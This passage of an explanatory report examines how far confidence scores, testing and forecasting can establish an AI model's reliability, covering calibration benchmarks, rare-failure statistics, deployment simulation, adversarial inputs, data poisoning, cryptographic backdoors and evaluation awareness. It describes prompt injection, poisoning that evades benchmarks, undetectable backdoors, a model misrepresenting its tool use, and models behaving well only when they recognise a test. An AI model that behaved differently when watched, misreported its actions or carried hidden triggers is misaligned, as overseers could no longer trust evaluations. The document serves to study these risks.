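A system can also use its confidence to decide when to abstain. It answers only if its confidence meets some threshold, and its developers measure the share of questions it answers and the error rate among those answers. In the example with 1,000 questions, a threshold of 90% leaves the 900 familiar questions and reduces the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the system also withholds 45 right answers. If the system reported 90% confidence for every question, no threshold would help, because it would answer either all the questions or none.

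If the confidence is calibrated, the answers given have an average confidence of at least t, so their error rate is at most 1 − t. This rate is also an average. The 45 wrong answers that remain have the same 95% confidence as the 855 right ones, and they could all concern one topic.

In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) describe a classifier that abstains based on the training data near an input rather than on the model's confidence. It looks for neighbouring examples both in the raw input and in the network's internal layers. It reports "I know" if the neighbours all support its prediction, "I may know" if they also support other labels, and "I don't know" if there are no neighbours or none support the prediction. These reports depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood, since a tiny one gives every input "I don't know" and a huge one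 gives every input "I may know". Unlike a single percentage, the scheme separates two reasons for doubt. Conflicting neighbours mean that more information about the case is needed, while an empty neighbourhood means that the case is new to the model.

How an agent reached its answer can also indicate when to discard it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, with a folder that held either only the relevant documents or a lot of other material as well. With the full folder, GPT-5.6-sol was right 88% of the time when it finished searching by itself, but only 44% of the time when it ran out of search budget and had to answer. Discarding these forced answers, a fifth of the total, would have lowered its error rate from 21% to 12%. The same rule would have discarded 55% of the attempts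 by Anthropic's Fable 5, even though 72% of those were right. The other four models rarely or never ran out of budget, so the rule would have made almost no difference to their results.

### How well language models' stated confidence works

The best-known measurements come from a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that each model must give an answer and a confidence, from which the testers calculate a calibration error, a measure of how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. When the benchmark came out, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points. By August 2025, the most accurate model scored 25% with an error of 50 points. Scale AI's figures from February 2026, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, put the new leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview,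 at 46% accuracy, with an error of still 50 points.

These figures probably make models look worse than they are on ordinary questions. Contributors could submit only questions that several frontier models had answered incorrectly, which selects for topics on which such models are confidently wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. An outside review suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong answers. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a cleaned-up version released in September 2026.

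On less adversarial questions, the best models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, ranging from calculations to facts that no model could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last at 0.367.

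A Brier score also rewards accuracy, so each score should be compared with what the same accuracy would earn if every answer had the same confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7% for every answer. Its actual score was better, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, which gives an equivalent baseline of 0.208. Relative to these baselines, the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than Gemini's did. However, this comparison relies on one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

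AUROC directly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it varies widely with the task. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.851 on one set of results but only 0.696 and 0.670 on two others. Its calibration error was never above 7.5 percentage points, so a user who looked only at calibration would have missed how weak the separation was. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

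*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a much better 0.919 for GPT-5 on medical cases. However, GPT-5 got about 94% of the 108 cases right, so the figure depends on roughly six wrong answers. The newer GPT-5.5 scored at the test's ceiling, so its separation could not be estimated. As models improve, researchers need larger or harder tests to find out whether confidence is lower on the answers models still get wrong.

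Part of the problem seems to be how models report confidence rather than what they represent internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. The activity that determines the model's stated percentage is almost unrelated to the activity behind this estimate, and adjusting the stated percentage to match the estimate substantially reduced the calibration error. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. An overseer may therefore get a more useful confidence score by presenting a model's answer to it as somebody else's.

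### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score is most useful on unfamiliar cases, where the model's track record is thinnest, but training a model to predict its own accuracy works least well there. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight language models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. After training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data. In other domains, it instead tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others.

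Consistency, like a majority vote over repeated runs, is misleading when a model always fails a task in the same way. Comparing several models has a similar weakness because, as Rudner and Toner note, they may all give the same wrong answer.

On an unusual task, higher confidence can even mean that an answer is less likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models judge authors' ages from their writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed so close to 88% that it was almost useless for judging any one answer. Across the six models, the confidence score was a much better guide to which model had produced an answer than to whether the answer was right.

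Language can also make an input unfamiliar. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined models from eight families in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and the other languages. A confidence threshold that a hospital has tuned on English questions may therefore let through a different share of errors on Swahili questions.

Sánchez's tests show that a high confidence score may be a poor guide to accuracy when the form of the input changes. On a quiz that required reading charts from images, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right on 97% of the questions and Gemini on 84%. Gemini did worst on the easier, single-step questions, getting only 68% of them right, while the other models got them all right.

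## Failures too rare for testing to show

Developers can check a confidence score only against failures they have seen. If a model fails once in a million uses, a test of ordinary size will probably contain no failures, and the model will score the same as one that never fails. Tail risk, the risk from the rarest and worst cases, barely affects an average. It matters most for systems that many people use, because a billion uses of this model would include about a thousand failures.

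### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose a model fails on each use with the same small probability p, and testers run it n times without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to learn it, so that they don't assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

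| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A billion uses is a realistic assumption. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

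The 300,000 failures in the table are an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a hospital has an old tool that makes a serious error in 0.2% of cases and a new one that has handled 1,000 cases without a serious error. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely puts the new tool's rate at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases, or about 0.1%. On that estimate, the hospital should expect fewer errors if it switches, whereas using the new tool's upper bound of 0.3% would favour keeping the old one.

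That estimate depends on the starting assumption. Another common way of representing ignorance, the Jeffreys prior, halves the estimate to 0.05%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend basing the starting assumption on whatever is already known about the system.

Both the bound and the estimates assume that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, and that testers recognise every failure. For AI, these assumptions are often a bigger problem than having too few tests.

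### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

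In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out how long testers would need to confirm that software has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

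Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to under 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

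Engineers have also tried running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs. If the programs failed independently, their combined failure rate would be tiny. But experiments found a much smaller improvement, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer started with no beliefs about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

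t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has even odds of lasting another 1,000. The same formula is approximately right for counts of uses. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next use also succeeds is 10,000/10,001, or 99.99%, but the chance that the next billion uses all succeed is about 0.001%. A user therefore has good reason to trust the next output, even though the developer has almost no reason to expect a deployment of that size to be free of failures.

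An observer needs strong evidence before testing begins to be confident that a system will run without failure for much longer than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered a good record with similar products, sound development methods and mathematical proofs about the design as sources of this evidence. They concluded that all of these help, but even together fall far short of the strictest requirements.

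In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computing now lets engineers simulate far more testing than before. Doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

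Butler and Finelli's estimate of a million years of testing doesn't carry over directly to AI. A developer can shorten the testing by running thousands of copies of a language model at once, but judging the outputs is harder. Flight software has a specification that defines the right response, while a long piece of advice or a complicated change to a program may have no such standard.

### Harms found after a drug's approval

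Medicine has a long record of harms that testing missed. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain the rule to people who assess drug safety in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and warn that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. They add that studies often define harms less precisely than benefits, so some harms that occur during a study may not be counted properly.

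Regulators seldom withdraw a drug. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that of 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, 22 later left the market, 19 for safety reasons. New warnings are much more common. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an analysis in which about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 needed significant safety action after approval.

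The proportion was higher for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA let onto the market early through its accelerated approval programme. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of them had a later safety action, half of these within 2.2 years of approval. Most of the actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. A late discovery doesn't necessarily mean approval was a mistake, because a drug that rarely causes serious harm can still do more good than harm overall.

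*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that monoclonal antibody drugs received boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, at a rate of 3.4% a year after approval. It suggests that trials before approval missed these harms partly because they included too few patient-years of treatment, and partly because developers and regulators were still learning how to assess this kind of drug.

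Rare failures of a popular AI model should happen much sooner after release than rare side effects of a drug, since a model can handle a billion queries within days. But they can be harder to notice, because someone who receives subtly wrong advice may never find out, whereas a patient with liver failure goes to a hospital.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Two prompts may both get a safe answer, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 20 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use such differences in probability to forecast failures that haven't yet happened.

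They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an output sampled from the model in response to that query shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The forecast then takes these steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many outputs or by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to words.
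3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, but it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise be crowded together near zero.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of queries that score higher. For the top score among 1,000 queries, this is about one in 1,000.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
6. Extend the line to the rarity that matters. For the worst of n queries, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
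7. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory shows that the upper tails of many distributions come to resemble one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale.

In an invented example, suppose the fitted line rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer:

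| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

The worst query in the test would produce the harmful behaviour 7% of the time, so a tester who tried it once would probably see nothing wrong. The line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce it more than a third of the time.

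Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single answer:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

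They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit harmful output. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

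The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. These large relative errors mostly involved very small probabilities, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

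Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the straight-line forecasts leaned towards caution.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

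None of these experiments forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and all drew test and deployment queries from the same source. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would have to extend the line over six orders of magnitude, with no data in between to check it.

### When deployment contains something new

A straight line through ordinary queries says little about queries of a different kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into parts to show when this matters. Apart from a remainder that is often small,

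forecast − true worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is noise that comes from estimating how rare the ten highest test scores are. Its distribution differs between models only in scale. On average it makes the forecast slightly too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates than overestimates. The curvature term arises if the true tail bends away from the line, and it can push the forecast in either direction.

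The occupancy term can only make the forecast too low. It appears when the test sample happens to lack a rare, dangerous kind of input that occurs in deployment. If one query in 5,000 is of this kind, a test of 500 queries will probably contain none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 200. All ten points on the line then come from ordinary queries, so even a close fit cannot show how the model responds to the dangerous ones.

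Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They selected prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model was too low by a factor of about 60.

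That is much worse than the 34% rate of underestimates in the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues had a model generate all the queries for each substance from one instruction, whereas the WildChat prompts came from many people with different purposes. Real use is more like WildChat, so the 34% figure is probably too optimistic for a public chatbot.

If a model's behaviour on common inputs is almost useless for predicting its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test sample and a large simulated deployment, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

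This procedure is risky because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In one version of the experiment, the model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training without a safeguard cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore applies a training signal only if following it would lower the relevant risk score.

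With that safeguard, training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game, compared with less than sixfold for training that simply reduced the risk. In a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the error fell 14-fold, about the same as with ordinary training for better performance. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error 3.2-fold.

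The risk score in the password game covered only the first unit of text in a reply, so a model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one of the larger models. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

These are encouraging results for small models, but the training used the same kinds of rare inputs as the final test. The results therefore don't show that a model becomes predictable on a kind of input that nobody thought to include. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of inputs for training, which is a serious limitation if the purpose is to avoid testing at that scale.

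### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reduce the risk of missing a kind of input by testing on what users actually ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other AI models count how often each known kind occurs.

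The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

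The percentages come from only 13 cases. The simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts got seven. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, in which both models scored zero on extremist content, so the test gave no prediction. When the comparison includes smaller changes, the simulation's lead narrows to 20 right against 16, out of 27 cases.

The simulation's predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. That assumption does well when little changes, but the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half.

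The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. A behaviour this common should appear many times in a large sample, so more conversations would not have corrected the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, the kind of problem that Littlewood and Strigini expected to matter more as testing became cheaper. OpenAI has since changed the part of the process that it suspects was mainly responsible.

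Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. To simulate coding agents' sessions, OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of the agents' tools, using the original conversation, the relevant code and records of past responses. When a GPT-5.4 model tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones, it did little better than chance. This suggests that developers can test an agent without letting it touch live systems, although a simulation that looks realistic to another model may still differ from real work in ways that matter.

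Models recognise the simulation as a test much less often than they recognise standard evaluations, but it can't reveal very rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, which let them rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for a sample of this size, but it assumes that testers notice even a single failure. A billion conversations could therefore still contain about 30,000 cases of a kind of misbehaviour the audit missed.

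Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%. They suggest including more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the biased sample. This could work for dangers that developers can anticipate, but it can't help if a new model has abilities or tools that no earlier conversation called on. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

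### What the tail means for one output

Even a perfect tail forecast describes a set of queries as a whole. If it predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries has a 37% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who submits one of them still can't tell whether hers is the worst or one of the thousands that carry almost no risk. The forecast is mainly useful to the developer, who is responsible for all 100,000.

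An elicitation probability, by contrast, applies to a single query. An overseer worried about one request could run the model on it several hundred times and count the harmful outputs. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers track the highest such probabilities during deployment as an early warning. But counting harmful outputs requires a way to recognise them, and an overseer who has one can apply it directly to the output in hand. Repeated runs would then show how likely the model was to fail, which would help the overseer decide whether to keep using it on similar requests.

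The 99.99% figure after 10,000 clean tests applies to a user's next output if her request is routine enough to be like a random draw from the requests tested. Her risk of a rare failure is then small, but whether it is small enough depends on how much harm an error would do.

The engineer whose agent proposes to shut down thousands of shared processes, by contrast, may have almost no record of similar commands. Hundreds of earlier commands did no harm, but nearly all of them may have been for reading files or running tests. In Schwarzer and Niekum's terms, the new command may be a rare kind of case that the sample lacked, and an attacker could deliberately produce such a case. If so, the engineer would be wrong to apply the 99.99% figure and should find out which processes the command would stop and who is using them.

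## Failures that an adversary or the model itself selects

The rule of three and the forecasts of rare failures assume that a system meets cases at random. Someone who wants the system to fail chooses the cases instead, so the failure rate over random cases is a poor guide to what will happen. A model can cause a similar problem without an attacker if it behaves well in tests it recognises and differently in real use.

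### A trigger that random tests miss

Suppose two models give identical outputs except on inputs that contain a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The first model handles those inputs correctly and the second gets them all wrong. Let ε be the probability that a test input contains the trigger. With h again 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one,

difference in accuracy = E[h₁(x, y) − h₂(x, y)] ≤ ε,

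because the two values of h are equal without the trigger and differ by at most 1 with it. Adding such a flaw to a model, or removing it, therefore changes the measured accuracy by at most ε.

Now let ε be 10^-12, one in a trillion. A secret sequence of three words from a list of 10,000 would be about this rare if the words in prompts were random. The chance that a million random tests include the trigger even once is

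1 − (1 − 10^-12)^1,000,000 ≈ 10^6 × 10^-12 = 10^-6.

The testers will almost certainly see no failure. By the rule of three, they can correctly put the failure rate below 0.0003%. Even a billion ordinary uses would have only a 0.1% chance of setting off the flaw by accident, but anyone who knows the three words can set it off every time.

If attackers account for a share q of all uses, the failure rate in deployment is

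q + (1 − q)ε.

If one use in a million comes from an attacker, the failure rate is about one in a million, which is a million times the rate for random inputs, and attackers cause nearly all the failures. More tests on ordinary cases would give a better estimate of ε but not of q, which depends on how many people know the trigger and what they can gain from it. Computer scientists distinguish average-case performance, over random inputs, from worst-case performance, on the input that does the most damage. A user who relies on an average to trust a single output assumes that nobody chose the input to cause an error.

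### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a model err. Such inputs can exist even if the developer did nothing wrong, as a much simplified image classifier shows. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and reports cancer if the total exceeds a threshold. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by δ, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about δ√d. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel by δ in the direction that raises the total, which then rises by δd.

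For an image of a million pixels, an attacker's change has 1,000 times the effect of random noise of the same size. A tester who adds noise to the images could find that the classifier's answers rarely change, even though a change too faint for a radiologist to see would reverse them.

Neural networks are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) dates the discovery of adversarial inputs to 2013 and describes them as widespread among classifiers. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Science* how a barely visible pattern could make a classifier switch from correctly diagnosing a mole as harmless to confidently diagnosing it as cancer. They noted that people in health care could have a financial motive to alter images this way, such as getting an insurer to pay for a procedure.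 Under the safety condition on knowledge, whether a radiologist knows that such an output is correct would depend partly on how easily someone could have altered the image.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines attacks through the text a user submits and through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. It warns that people can still trick heavily safeguarded commercial models into producing harmful outputs.

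An AI agent also reads text that its user didn't write, such as web pages and emails. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in that text. Models have become better at resisting this, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark from the outside company Gray Swan. But the score covers only the attacks in the benchmark, and an attacker who finds a working attack can reuse it many times.

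### Corrupted training data

Attackers can also poison a model's training data, changing it so that the model learns something they want. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that medical language models are exposed because developers train them largely on public text and researchers share the trained models with one another.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack by replacing one in every 100,000 units of text in a popular training collection with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely than models trained on clean data to repeat medical errors, but they scored just as well on the standard benchmarks for medical language models.

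These models didn't need a trigger, and their errors could appear in answers to ordinary medical questions. The benchmarks missed the errors because they didn't measure the harm that the poisoning caused, which is a different reason from the one in the trillion-to-one example. A larger sample of the same benchmark questions would not have helped much. Alber and colleagues had more success checking the statements in each output against a database of established medical relationships. This check caught about 92% of the harmful content.

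An attacker with access to a finished model can be more precise. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They tried this with 1,025 facts, and the model still performed about as well on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that tested the altered model on general medical knowledge would have little reason to suspect the one changed answer.

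### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a tester cannot find some hidden flaws even by searching for them instead of sampling at random. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by slightly changing it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

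Their first proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. To find such an input without the key, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. Even someone who had seen several of the altered applications could not make a new one.

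In the second proof, the bank may inspect everything, including the training data and every weight. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

| | The bank can only submit inputs | The bank can inspect the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers from certain methods that learn from random features |
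| What no efficient tester can do | Find a single input on which the clean and altered versions differ | Tell an altered model from a clean one |
| What the proof assumes | Nobody can efficiently forge the signatures | Certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), are too hard to solve efficiently |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, although much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. The methods in the right-hand column are far simpler than those behind a frontier model. One of them produces a network with a single hidden layer, a result Goldwasser and colleagues present as a proof of concept. The result for any classifier does not cover a tester who looks inside the classifier, where the signature check might be visible. The theorems describe what a dishonest developer could do and are not evidence that any developer has done it.

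They also don't show that all tampering is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expected backdoors that rely on corrupted data to be easier to find, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) is consistent with this. Someone who can only slip documents into a training collection has much less power than the company that runs the training.

If a developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method, though, no test can certify that a particular classifier from an untrusted source is robust. Suppose that without the backdoor, the method produced classifiers with no adversarial inputs. The developer could still produce a classifier that no test could distinguish from these but that was open to attack on every input.

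Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it:

- The developer could prove that it had run the training correctly. It would also have to prove that its random numbers were honest, and this only works if the client already knows which training method to ask for.
- The client could train the model a little further. The backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
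- The client could add random noise to each input before the model sees it. This can work if the client knows how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

Two of the four researchers, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, returned in 2025 to the problem of removing backdoors without detecting them. A user can also avoid the problem by checking the output instead of the model, if there is a check whose guarantee doesn't depend on the output's source.

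### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, ordinary use triggers the bad behaviour, and nobody needs a secret key. That trigger is rare during testing and common afterwards. Volkswagen built something similar into its diesel cars. American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars' software detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly during them than on the road.

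A language model may follow such a rule without anyone having intended it. Training may have discouraged bad behaviour only in situations that resembled tests, or the model may reason that an action in a simulation can't hurt anyone.

Medical researchers can partly correct for how patients react to being in a trial. In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are getting the drug or a dummy pill, so their expectations can't favour either group. But they do know they are in a trial, and they may take better care of themselves because someone is watching. If both groups do this equally, much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare them.

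Safety tests of AI models, like other benchmarks, usually lack a control group, so the effect of a model's reaction to being tested can't cancel out. It distorts the estimate of how often the model will misbehave in use. Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem if one of them recognises tests more often or reacts to them more strongly.

Let a be the share of test runs in which a model takes the situation for a test. Let r₁ be its failure rate in those runs and r₀ its failure rate in the others. Then

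measured failure rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

Suppose the model classifies 96% of evaluation runs as likely tests and never fails in those, but fails in 5% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%. If the model seldom classifies ordinary work as a likely test, its failure rate there will be close to 5%, about 25 times the measured rate.

The testers could count only the runs without suspicion, but this would leave 40 of 1,000 runs. If none of the 40 failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three. The 40 might also be unusual in other ways, such as involving very short tasks.

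The 96% in this example comes from a real test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the pre-release test, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

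A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it is not. It may also raise the possibility just as often when it works for paying customers. Its suspicion would then not distinguish tests from ordinary use, so the model could not use it to behave differently in tests. Measuring how well Mythos 5.2 recognises tests would require knowing how often it raises the possibility in ordinary use as well.

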